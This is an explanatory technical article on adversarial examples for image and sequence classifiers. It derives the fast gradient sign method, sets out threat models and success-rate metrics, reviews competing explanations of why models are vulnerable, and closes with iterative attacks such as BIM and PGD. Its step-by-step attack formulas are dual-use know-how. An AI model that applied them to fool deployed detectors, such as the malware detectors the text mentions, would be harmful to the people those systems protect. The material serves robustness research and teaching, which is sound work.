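# The fast gradient sign method and adversarial examples for recurrent and sequence models

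## What is an adversarial example, and what changes when the model reads a sequence?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The change is often too small for a person to notice, such as a faint pattern over a photograph or a quiet hiss under a voice recording. Researchers study these inputs partly because attackers may use them, for instance to get a malicious program past a malware detector, and partly because they show how a model behaves in the worst case. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) illustrates why random testing is not enough to show this worst case. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, whereas a deliberate search can be far more likely to find it.

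*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" and reported the effect in image classifiers. On handwritten digits, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to 0%, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times stronger, left it at 51%. So the direction of the change mattered far more than its size. Many of the altered images also misled other networks, including some trained on different data.

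### The smallest change and the fixed budget

Write $x$ for the input, $y$ for its correct label, $C(x)$ for the label the model assigns, and $\delta$ for the change. One definition looks for the smallest change that makes the answer wrong:

$$\rho(x) = \min \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x+\delta) \neq y,$$

where $\|\delta\|$ is some measure of size. The other definition fixes a budget $\varepsilon$ in advance and accepts any altered input $x'$ with $\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon$ and $C(x') \neq y$. Attacks of the second kind usually search within the budget for the input with the highest loss, the number that training drives down and that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label.

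The two definitions carry the same information about a single input, because an adversarial example within budget $\varepsilon$ exists exactly when $\rho(x) \le \varepsilon$. If we knew $\rho$ for every test input, we could therefore plot the model's accuracy against the budget. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, draw such curves from real attacks. For an attack that minimises the change, they count at each $\varepsilon$ how many of the changes it found are no larger than $\varepsilon$. For an attack with a fixed budget, they run a binary search on each input for the lowest $\varepsilon$ at which the attack works. Neither method gives the true curve, because finding the exact minimum is usually intractable, and a smaller change than the one the attack found may exist.

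Over a test set, the average change needed to fool a model and its accuracy under attack at a fixed budget can rank models differently. Suppose an attack must change half of the inputs by 0.01 and the other half by 0.5 to fool model A, but must change every input by 0.1 to fool model B. Model A has the larger average (0.255 against 0.1), yet at a budget of 0.05 it withstands attack on only half of the inputs, while model B withstands attack on all of them. At a budget of 0.2 the order reverses, with A still at half and B at zero. Dong and colleagues found such reversals among published defences, so they distrust comparisons at a single budget.

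### The threat model

A perturbation budget means little without a threat model, which specifies exactly what changes the attacker may make, what result the attacker wants, and what the attacker knows about the model.

Three measures of size dominate the literature, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define them as follows for a change with coordinates $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n$:

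- $L_\infty$, the largest single change: $\max_i |\delta_i|$.
- $L_2$, the Euclidean length: $\sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \dots + \delta_n^2}$.
- $L_0$, the number of positions changed: how many $\delta_i$ differ from zero.

The change $(0.1, -0.1, 0.1, -0.1)$ has $L_\infty$ size 0.1, $L_2$ size 0.2 and $L_0$ size 4. The change $(0.2, 0, 0, 0)$ has the same $L_2$ size, but its largest coordinate is twice as big and it has one nonzero coordinate instead of four.

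*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack that moves every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. The paper also gives a physical argument for $L_\infty$. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and so discard anything below 1/255 of the range, and a classifier has no good reason to change its answer over differences that the sensor would discard. None of the three measures matches human perception exactly, as Carlini and Wagner concede, and real attackers need not keep their changes small under any of them. Carlini and colleagues defend the measures on the narrower grounds that a model that cannot resist small changes of this kind will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker, though a model that resists them may fail too.

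An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label $t$, so that $C(x') = t$. With two classes, these attacks are equivalent. With more, the result of a targeted attack depends on how the experimenter picks the target. Carlini and Wagner report results for a random wrong label, the easiest one to produce and the hardest.

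A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters, and can therefore compute its gradients. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge, but Dong and colleagues distinguish several kinds. Some can query the model and see its output probabilities, others see only the final label, and others build their examples on a substitute model and hope that they also fool the target model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) notes that the same terms are used for slightly different threat models. White-box tests are more informative, because a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, while the reverse does not follow.

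Papers disagree on whether computing effort belongs in the threat model. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) includes it among the attacker's capabilities. *Obfuscated Gradients* rejects artificial limits on it, arguing that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. The second position seems right for judging a model's worst case, because an adversarial example that takes longer to find still fools the model. There is little disagreement that a success rate has meaning only under a stated threat model, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns against directly comparing rates across different threat models.

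### Recurrent networks, LSTMs and embeddings

An image classifier takes in its whole input at once. A recurrent network takes a sequence $x_1, \dots, x_T$ one step at a time, where each $x_t$ is itself a vector, such as the numbers that describe a short slice of sound. It carries a hidden state $h_t$ from step to step. In the simple form that Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, use to set out the problem, the update is

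$$h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b), \qquad z_t = V h_t + a.$$

The network multiplies the previous state by one matrix of weights and the new input by another, adds the results and a constant, and squashes each coordinate into the range from −1 to 1 to get the new state. The output $z_t$ is a weighted sum of the new state plus a constant. The weights $W$, $U$ and $V$ stay the same at every step, so one network can handle sequences of any length. An attacker's change to $x_1$ alters $h_1$, which alters $h_2$, and so on to the end, where its effect may combine with those of changes made at later steps. Attackers compute these effects by unrolling the network, which means writing it as an ordinary deep network with one copy of the same weights per time step.

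Simple recurrent networks are hard to train on long sequences, because the training signal tends to vanish or explode on its way back through many steps. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, adds a memory cell $c_t$ and controls it with gates. The form now standard has three gates and a candidate for new content:

$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f) && \text{(forget gate)}\\
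i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) && \text{(input gate)}\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o) && \text{(output gate)}\\
g_t &= \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g) && \text{(candidate)}\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, whose values lie between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The forget gate controls how much of the old memory the cell keeps, the input gate controls how much of the candidate it adds, and the output gate controls how much of the memory it passes to the hidden state.

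Suppose one coordinate of the forget gate stays at 0.9. A change of 0.1 to that coordinate of the memory then shrinks to $0.1 \times 0.9^{10} \approx 0.035$ after ten steps. This calculation assumes that nothing else changes, but the altered memory also changes $h_t$, which feeds into every gate at the next step.

A network computes with numbers, so words must first be converted into them. The simplest encoding gives each word a vector as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in that word's place and zeros elsewhere. An embedding replaces this vector with a much shorter one of real numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts tend to have vectors that are close together. Papernot and colleagues built a film-review classifier with a dictionary of 10,000 frequent words, plus one entry for all other words, and an embedding of 128 numbers per word. A 71-word review, which is about the average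 length in their data, enters the LSTM as 9,088 numbers.

### What a sequence adds

For a sequence, the attacker's budget $\varepsilon$ can limit the change at each step, so that $\|\delta_t\| \le \varepsilon$ for every $t$, or the change to the whole sequence. These limits are equivalent under $L_\infty$, because the largest change in the sequence is the largest of the per-step maxima. Under $L_2$, a per-step budget of $\varepsilon$ allows a total norm of up to $\varepsilon\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps, which for 100 steps is ten times what a whole-sequence budget of $\varepsilon$ allows. Papernot and colleagues suggest a third option, which is to count the steps changed. Replacing one word then counts as one change, even if all 128 numbers in its embedding change.

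A sequence of $T$ steps with $d$ numbers per step gives the attacker $Td$ numbers to adjust, so the same per-step budget allows more total change on a long recording than on a short one. If the attacker may insert or delete steps, the difference $x' - x$ is no longer meaningful. Inserting one word at the front of a 71-word review changes the word at nearly every position, even though it is a single edit. Threat models that permit insertions therefore need an edit distance, which counts insertions, deletions and replacements. *Generating Textual Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Models* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) describes how many text models pad short inputs with zeros up to a fixed length. The experimenter has to decide whether the attacker may write in this padding.

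Sound and sensor readings vary almost continuously, but only finitely many embeddings correspond to words. An attacker who moves an embedding slightly in the best direction will therefore usually land on a point that matches no word. A model can fail at such points without failing on any text a person could type. Conversely, a harmless synonym may lie well beyond the allowed distance from the original word. Robustness to small changes in embeddings therefore does not establish robustness to word replacement, or vice versa. Zhang and colleagues add that a small edit to a text is easy to see and may change its meaning. For example, if the attacker deletes a "not", the model may be right to change its answer.

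Finally, the output may be a sequence too, as in translation or forecasting, and then "wrong" needs a definition of its own. Papernot and colleagues let the attacker choose a target sequence $y^*$ and look for the smallest change that brings the model's output $f(x+\delta)$ close to it:

$$\min \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|f(x+\delta) - y^*\| < \Delta.$$

The tolerance $\Delta$ strongly affects how hard the attack is. If $\Delta$ is tiny, the output must match the target $y^*$ almost exactly, while a large $\Delta$ can make the attack trivial because the unaltered output may already lie within $\Delta$ of $y^*$. The condition describes a targeted attack; in an untargeted version, the output would have to move at least $\Delta$ away from the correct sequence. Both versions suit numerical outputs. For a transcript or a translation, the experimenter must decide whether success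 means one wrong word, some share of wrong words, or the attacker's full chosen sentence, and the same attack can have very different success rates under these criteria.

### Counting successes

Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly when nobody has altered them. The attack success rate is the share of those correctly classified inputs that the attack turns into errors. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. They fit together as

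$$\text{accuracy under attack} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate}),$$

provided that the attacker leaves alone the inputs the model already gets wrong. Otherwise an attack may push a few of those onto the right label by accident. Because a stronger attack might succeed where this one failed, accuracy under attack can overstate robustness; verified accuracy, the share of inputs for which a proof rules out every allowed change, cannot.

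Published figures do not all use the same total. Take 1,000 test inputs, of which a model classifies 800 correctly, and an untargeted attack that turns 600 of those 800 into errors:

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 800 / 1,000 | 80% |
| Attack success rate | 600 / 800 | 75% |
| Successes over all inputs | 600 / 1,000 | 60% |
| Error rate under attack | 800 / 1,000 | 80% |
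| Accuracy under attack | 200 / 1,000 | 20% |

This attack could be reported as 60%, 75% or 80% effective, depending on how success is measured. Dong and colleagues divide the number of successes by the number of correctly classified inputs for untargeted attacks, but by the number of all inputs for targeted ones. Goodfellow and colleagues report error rates. Carlini and colleagues note that papers also disagree about what counts as an adversarial example. Many require the model to classify the original input correctly, while others count any change of answer, even if the first answer was wrong. Including inputs that were already misclassified also lowers the average distance between original and adversarial inputs. Carlini and Wagner observe that if a classifier is 80% accurate, the easiest attack needs no change on 20% of inputs, so those inputs add zeros to the average.

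The choice of data can hide the difference between the error rate under attack and the attack success rate. Papernot and colleagues report an error rate of 100% under attack on their training reviews. The model had classified all of those reviews correctly beforehand, so the two rates are the same. On their test reviews, clean accuracy was 78.21%. An attack that succeeded on half of the correctly classified test reviews would produce an error rate of about 61%, and more than a third of those errors would have occurred without the attack.

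## How does the fast gradient sign method work, and when is it exact?

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, choosing its direction by treating the loss as linear, which is roughly true close to any one input. The maximum of a linear function inside a box can be found without a search. Finding the input with the highest actual loss within the budget is usually intractable for a neural network, because the loss is a complicated function of hundreds or thousands of numbers.

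### Deriving the step

Let $J(x, y)$ be the loss of a trained model on an input $x$ with correct label $y$. Training holds the inputs fixed and adjusts the weights; an attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input. The gradient $g = \nabla_x J(x, y)$ lists, for each input coordinate, how fast the loss rises as that coordinate rises. For a small change $\delta$,

$$J(x+\delta, y) \approx J(x, y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i.$$

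Under an $L_\infty$ budget the attacker may move each coordinate by at most $\varepsilon$, so $\delta$ must stay inside a box of half-width $\varepsilon$. Each term of the sum involves only one coordinate, which means the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time. Where $g_i$ is positive the best choice is $\delta_i = +\varepsilon$, and where it is negative the best choice is $\delta_i = -\varepsilon$. Either way the term contributes $\varepsilon |g_i|$. Putting the coordinates together gives the formula that Goodfellow and colleagues published:

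$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y)).$$

The linear approximation predicts that the loss will rise by $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. The sizes of the slopes affect this prediction but not the step itself. A coordinate with a slope of 0.001 moves as far as one with a slope of 3, because $L_\infty$ limits each coordinate separately, so moving one doesn't reduce how far the others can move.

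Backpropagation, which computes gradients during training, also computes $g$, so the attack takes about as much computation as one training step on one example. The earlier method of Szegedy and colleagues required a full numerical optimisation for each input. With images, attackers usually clip the result to keep every pixel within its valid range. The formula is the same for a recurrent network, and backpropagating through the unrolled network gives one gradient vector per time step.

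### Other norms and chosen targets

The same reasoning gives a different step if we measure the size of the perturbation differently. The table shows an example with two inputs, a gradient of $(3, -4)$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

| Limit on the change | Best step on the linearised loss | Predicted rise in loss | Example: step and rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ (largest single change) | $\varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(g)$ | $\varepsilon \lVert g \rVert_1$ | $(0.1, -0.1)$, 0.7 |
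| $L_2$ (Euclidean length) | $\varepsilon\, g / \lVert g \rVert_2$ | $\varepsilon \lVert g \rVert_2$ | $(0.06, -0.08)$, 0.5 |
| $L_1$ (sum of absolute changes) | whole budget on the steepest coordinate | $\varepsilon \max_i \lvert g_i \rvert$ | $(0, -0.1)$, 0.4 |

Here $\lVert g \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute slopes. Under $L_2$, the best step is the gradient rescaled to length $\varepsilon$. Tanay and Griffin (2016) use this version in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They call the choice of $L_\infty$ reasonable but arbitrary, because $L_\infty$ treats a change to one corner pixel as the same size as an equal change to every pixel.

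In the $L_2$ version for sequences, an attacker with a separate budget for each time step normalises the gradient at each step and moves every $x_t$ by the full $\varepsilon$. If one budget covers the whole sequence, the attacker normalises the whole gradient once, and most of the change goes to the time steps where the loss is steepest.

To aim for a chosen wrong label $t$, the attacker computes the loss as if $t$ were correct and steps downhill:

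$$x' = x - \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, t)).$$

Goodfellow and colleagues tested a related attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They started from random noise and added a multiple of the gradient of the chosen class's probability. After one step, the model assigned the chosen class 75.3% of the time on average, with rates of 100% for frogs and trucks but only 24.7% for airplanes. Because they started from noise, these rates do not measure how easily one step can make the model classify a photograph of a frog as an airplane.

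### Why many small changes add up

For example, a linear model might compute a score $s = w \cdot x + b$ from 1,000 inputs and choose the class by the sign of the score. If every weight is either $0.1$ or $-0.1$, and the attack moves each input by $\varepsilon = 0.05$ in the direction that lowers the score, each change lowers the score by $0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.005$. Together, the changes lower it by $1{,}000 \times 0.005 = 5$.

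Random noise of the same size changes the score far less. If each input moves by $+0.05$ or $-0.05$ independently and with equal probability, the contributions mostly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of $0.005 \times \sqrt{1{,}000} \approx 0.16$. The attack shifts the score by 5, about 32 times that standard deviation, although it moves each input by the same amount as the noise. If the score starts at 2, which a sigmoid converts to a probability of 88%, the attack lowers it to −3, or about 5%. Noise would have to lower the score by more than twelve standard deviations to reach zero.

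With $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, the attack shifts a linear model's score by $\varepsilon m n$. Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that a simple linear model can have adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions, because the allowed change per input, $\varepsilon$, stays fixed while the total shift grows with $n$.

Tanay and Griffin object that the original score also grows with $n$ if the weights and pixels keep the same distribution, so the ratio of shift to score stays constant. To test this, they enlarged images of handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 pixels to 200 × 200, which multiplied the number of inputs by about 51, and trained a linear classifier at each size. Fooling the classifier on 99% of the test images took a Euclidean change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both equal a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel, so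 the higher resolution did not make the images easier to attack.

Tanay and Griffin are right that adding inputs doesn't change the ratio of the attacker's change to the signal, but high dimension still matters because it lets a model become accurate using signals that are each smaller than the attacker's budget. Suppose each input has an average signal of 0.02 towards the correct class, plus independent random variation with a standard deviation of 0.3. A classifier that adds up ten such inputs is right about 58% of the time, and one that adds up 1,000 is right about 98% of the time. In both cases, a change of 0.05 per input outweighs the signal. With 1,000 inputs, this attack moves the average score from 20 to −30 and makes the classifier wrong about 99.9% of the time.

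### When one step is enough

For logistic regression, the fast gradient sign method finds the worst allowed change exactly. Label the two classes $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. The loss is

$$J = \log(1 + e^{-y(w \cdot x + b)}),$$

and its gradient with respect to $x$ is $-y\,w$ multiplied by a positive number. The attack therefore moves each coordinate by $-\varepsilon y \cdot \text{sign}(w_i)$, which lowers the margin $y(w \cdot x + b)$ by exactly $\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$. No change inside the box can lower it further, and the loss always rises as the margin falls. The highest loss in the box is therefore

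$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1 - y(w \cdot x + b)}\right).$$

Goodfellow and colleagues print this formula with the first term multiplied by $y$ as well, which is correct only for $y = 1$. The loss is curved, so the linear approximation gives the wrong size for the increase in loss. The approximation still gives the right direction, because the loss depends on the input only through a linear score.

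If an exact attack fails, that proves no allowed change can make the model wrong. It fails when the margin is greater than $\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$, so the smallest harmful change $\rho(x)$ is the margin divided by $\lVert w \rVert_1$. In the example with 1,000 inputs, $\lVert w \rVert_1 = 100$, so a prediction with a margin of 2 is safe for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.02.

The fast gradient sign method is not exact in general for softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to more than two classes. For each wrong class $j$, the best direction is $\text{sign}(w_j - w_y)$, where $w_j$ and $w_y$ are the weights for the wrong and correct classes. The gradient of the loss is the sum of the differences $w_j - w_y$, each weighted by the probability the model gives that wrong class, and the sign of this sum may match none of the best directions. An attacker can make the method exact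 by trying each wrong class separately.

In a deep network, the slopes change as the input moves. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is piecewise linear, and the gradient describes only the piece that contains $x$. Suppose that in some direction the loss rises at a rate of 1 for the first 0.03 and then falls at a rate of 2. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the attack steps past the peak and lands where the loss is 0.11 lower than at the start, so it would miss any adversarial example at the peak. An LSTM has no linear pieces, because its sigmoid and tanh functions curve everywhere. A failed one-step attack on a deep network therefore does not rule out an adversarial example, which is why later attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

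### The results from 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the attack mainly on MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, and on CIFAR-10. Their maxout networks are deep networks in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. Radial basis function (RBF) networks, which they included for contrast, respond strongly only near particular points in the input space.

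| Model | Data | $\varepsilon$ | Error rate under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% | – |
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

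The logistic regression model had an error rate of only 1.6% on unaltered images. Because the attack is exact for this model, the model's true robust accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.25$ is about 1%, and a better attack could not lower it. The attack is not exact for the maxout network, so the network's 10.6% accuracy under attack on MNIST is only an upper limit on its true robust accuracy.

A budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the full brightness range, so people can easily see the changes. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it by arguing that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank, and that people can still read the altered digits. The CIFAR-10 budget is about a fifth of the standard deviation of the preprocessed pixel values. The picture that made the method famous used a far smaller budget, 0.007, which is about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store. *Adversarial Examples in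 Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces this picture, in which the image classifier GoogLeNet correctly labels a photograph as a panda but labels the altered copy as a gibbon with high confidence. The picture shows only one example, so it doesn't give a success rate.

Two further tests examined whether adversarial examples come from the quirks of individual models or from the way models learn. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks still had an error rate of 91.1% when the attack targeted the whole ensemble, and 87.9% when it targeted only one member. A model trained to capture the distribution of the images as well as their labels had an error rate of 97.5%. Training on FGSM examples helped much more, reducing a maxout network's error rate under the same attack to 17.9%.

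### Does linearity cause adversarial examples?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. They observed that engineers design LSTMs, ReLUs and maxout networks to behave in very linear ways because this makes them easier to train, and tune sigmoid networks to spend most of their time in the range where the sigmoid is nearly straight. In their view, the linearity that makes networks easier to train also makes them easier to attack. Some earlier explanations had instead blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples lie in tiny, improbable pockets throughout the input space, much as the rational numbers are scattered among the reals.

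"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" gives the success of a linear attack that needs little computation as its first evidence that adversarial examples result from linearity. It also plots a maxout network's scores for all ten digits as one image is moved along the attack direction. The scores changed along nearly straight lines, and the wrong answers covered a wide, unbroken range of $\varepsilon$, which would not be expected if adversarial examples lay in isolated pockets.

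Their third argument is about transfer, the tendency of an example built for one model to fool others. If networks trained on similar data all resemble the same linear classifier, they should make the same mistakes. When an example fooled both a maxout network and a softmax model, the two chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For the maxout network and an RBF network, the figure was 54.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that linearity does not explain every shared mistake.

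For LSTMs, the argument is based only on their design, because the 2014 experiments cover only image classifiers. An LSTM's memory update is linear in the old memory if the gates stay fixed, but an attacker who changes the input also changes the gates.

Linearity also does not explain why some linear models are robust. Tanay and Griffin built two classes of 100 × 100 images whose left halves contained random noise and whose right halves were entirely black or entirely white. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class separated them perfectly, ignoring the noise and weighting the whole right half about equally. To change its answer, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, which people also see as halfway between the classes. In the formula for $\rho(x)$, a linear model's robustness depends on how large the margin is compared with the weights, and linearity does not determine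 that ratio.

### Boundary tilting and non-robust features

Tanay and Griffin offer a geometric alternative. Natural images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, so they lie close to a thin sheet in the space of possible inputs. A decision boundary, the surface where the model's answer changes, can divide this sheet correctly but tilt so far that it passes close to the data on either side. The tilt barely affects accuracy because almost no data lie in that direction.

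They calculate an example in which the variance is 1 along the sheet and one millionth across it. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the classification of only 0.2% of the data. But for a point on the sheet one unit from where the boundary crosses it, the shortest distance to the boundary drops from 0.99 to 0.16. This explains how a model can be both accurate and fragile, and why the changes that fool it look like noise to people. In their experiments with linear classifiers, weak regularisation (too little penalty on complicated solutions) let the boundary tilt to fit chance patterns in the training data. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the idea to deep networks and conjectures that training on adversarial examples removes the tilt.

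On this account, the strongest adversarial examples are a symptom of overfitting. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue instead that models are vulnerable because they have learned patterns that really do predict the label. They define a feature as any function $f$ that converts an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst allowed change:

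$$\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta} \, y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

Here $\rho$ is a threshold for usefulness, unrelated to the smallest harmful change $\rho(x)$. A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. The weak inputs in the earlier example are non-robust features because each has a correlation of about 0.07 with the label, and an attack with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ changes that correlation to −0.10.

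To show that such features exist in real images, they altered each training image slightly so that an existing model assigned it to a different class, then labelled the image with that wrong class. To a person, every image in the new training set looks mislabelled. They trained new models on this set and tested them on ordinary images with correct labels. When they chose the wrong classes at random, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 63.3%, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. When they chose each wrong class by a fixed rule based on the original class, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer, accuracy was still 43.7%. The small alterations must therefore have carried information that helps to classify ordinary images.

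The account also explains transfer, since models trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features. Of five network designs, those that learned best from the mislabelled set were also fooled most often by transferred examples. But Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that every adversarial example works this way, and they cite examples that Preetum Nakkiran constructed without exploiting non-robust features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) goes further and questions whether non-robust features are useful.

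### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples, and they raise a problem with each of the older explanations. Multi-step attacks beat FGSM, which suggests that curvature matters and that linearity is not the full explanation. They also cite work that found adversarial examples on the data manifold, which counts against any explanation that requires the attacker to leave it. Finally, they argue that dropping non-robust features would not explain why robust models change so broadly.

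The proposed broad change is to the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to one class. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while the natural images of a class extend in about 10. A set that large passes close to almost every input, so a small change to an input is enough to move it into the set. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have sets with fewer dimensions, though even the most robust network's sets had about 250. This is a correlation, and making a network robust might shrink these sets even if their size didn't cause its weakness.

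Another recent explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The directions that represent the features cannot all be perpendicular, so activating one feature slightly activates others. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that an attacker can activate many features a little so that their side effects add up on a single target, much as small changes add up in a linear score. They tested this in toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and training on adversarial examples reduced superposition. In a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could only change robustness and look for indirect signs of superposition, so the evidence that superposition causes vulnerability comes from the toy networks.

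Some of this work combines the older accounts. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) proposes that linearity makes gradient attacks possible and that the arrangement of features determines which directions are sensitive. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) suggests that training on adversarial examples makes models drop non-robust features because those features raise the loss under attack and interfere with other features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that manipulate non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which do not. This implies that no single mechanism covers every case. The paper also reports that datasets meant to contain only robust features still contain non-robust ones.

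Direct measurements support part of the 2014 account. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 CIFAR-10 test images and searched for the decision boundary nearest to each, then for the nearest one in a perpendicular direction, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next, and the boundary generally stayed close in the directions between them. Adversarial examples therefore occupy broad regions rather than isolated pockets, as Goodfellow and colleagues claimed. But the boundaries were curved, and they became flatter after training on adversarial examples. If flatness itself were the weakness, that training should have made the networks easier to fool. Paiton and colleagues, like Salvatore and colleagues, studied image models, so these findings remain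 untested on LSTMs.

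## What do stronger attacks find that one gradient step misses?

One gradient step can miss an adversarial example because the loss curves within the perturbation budget, so that a full step of $\varepsilon$ jumps over a peak, or because the gradient at the original input points in an unhelpful direction. Researchers developed most of the stronger attacks for image classifiers, but these attacks need only the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which an unrolled recurrent network also provides. The results in this section date from 2014 to 2020 and describe old networks, but they still matter because of the failures they exposed.

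### Many small steps

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced the basic iterative method (BIM). It repeats the fast gradient sign step with a smaller step size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{k+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_k + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_k, y))\big).$$

The clipping keeps every coordinate within $\varepsilon$ of its original value and inside the valid range. On pixel values from 0 to 255, Kurakin and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$ and took $\min(\varepsilon + 4, 1.25\varepsilon)$ steps, which is enough for a pixel to move the full $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 16$, the attack takes 20 steps and needs 20 gradient evaluations instead of one.

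Taking small steps corrects the overshoot. In the earlier example, where the loss peaks after a change of 0.03, BIM with steps of 0.01 reaches the peak in three steps and then moves back and forth across it, because the gradient changes sign there.

A targeted variant, the iterative least-likely class method, steps towards the class to which the network gives the lowest probability. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, a second 2016 paper by the same authors, compared the attacks on Inception v3, which sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. On 1,000 images at $\varepsilon = 16$, taking more steps with BIM raised the error rate from FGSM's 65% to 78%, and changing the loss to target the least likely class raised it to 100% (all figures to the nearest percent).

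### Random starts

BIM always starts from the original input, so it always climbs towards the same peak. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Madry and colleagues introduced in 2017, starts from a random point in the box instead:

$$x_0 = x + u, \quad u_i \sim \text{Uniform}(-\varepsilon, \varepsilon), \qquad x_{k+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x_k + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_k, y))\big).$$

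Here $\Pi_\varepsilon$ is the projection, which replaces a point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside it. Under $L_\infty$, this is the same clipping as in BIM. Under $L_2$, the attacker follows the normalised gradient and shrinks any change longer than $\varepsilon$ to length $\varepsilon$. According to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), Madry and colleagues regarded BIM as essentially projected gradient descent, so the random start is the main difference between the two.

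The attacker can repeat the search from several starting points and needs only one of them to succeed. With $N$ steps from each of $R$ starting points, the attack takes $NR$ gradient evaluations per input. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, tested their models with 50 steps from each of ten starting points, or 500 evaluations per input.

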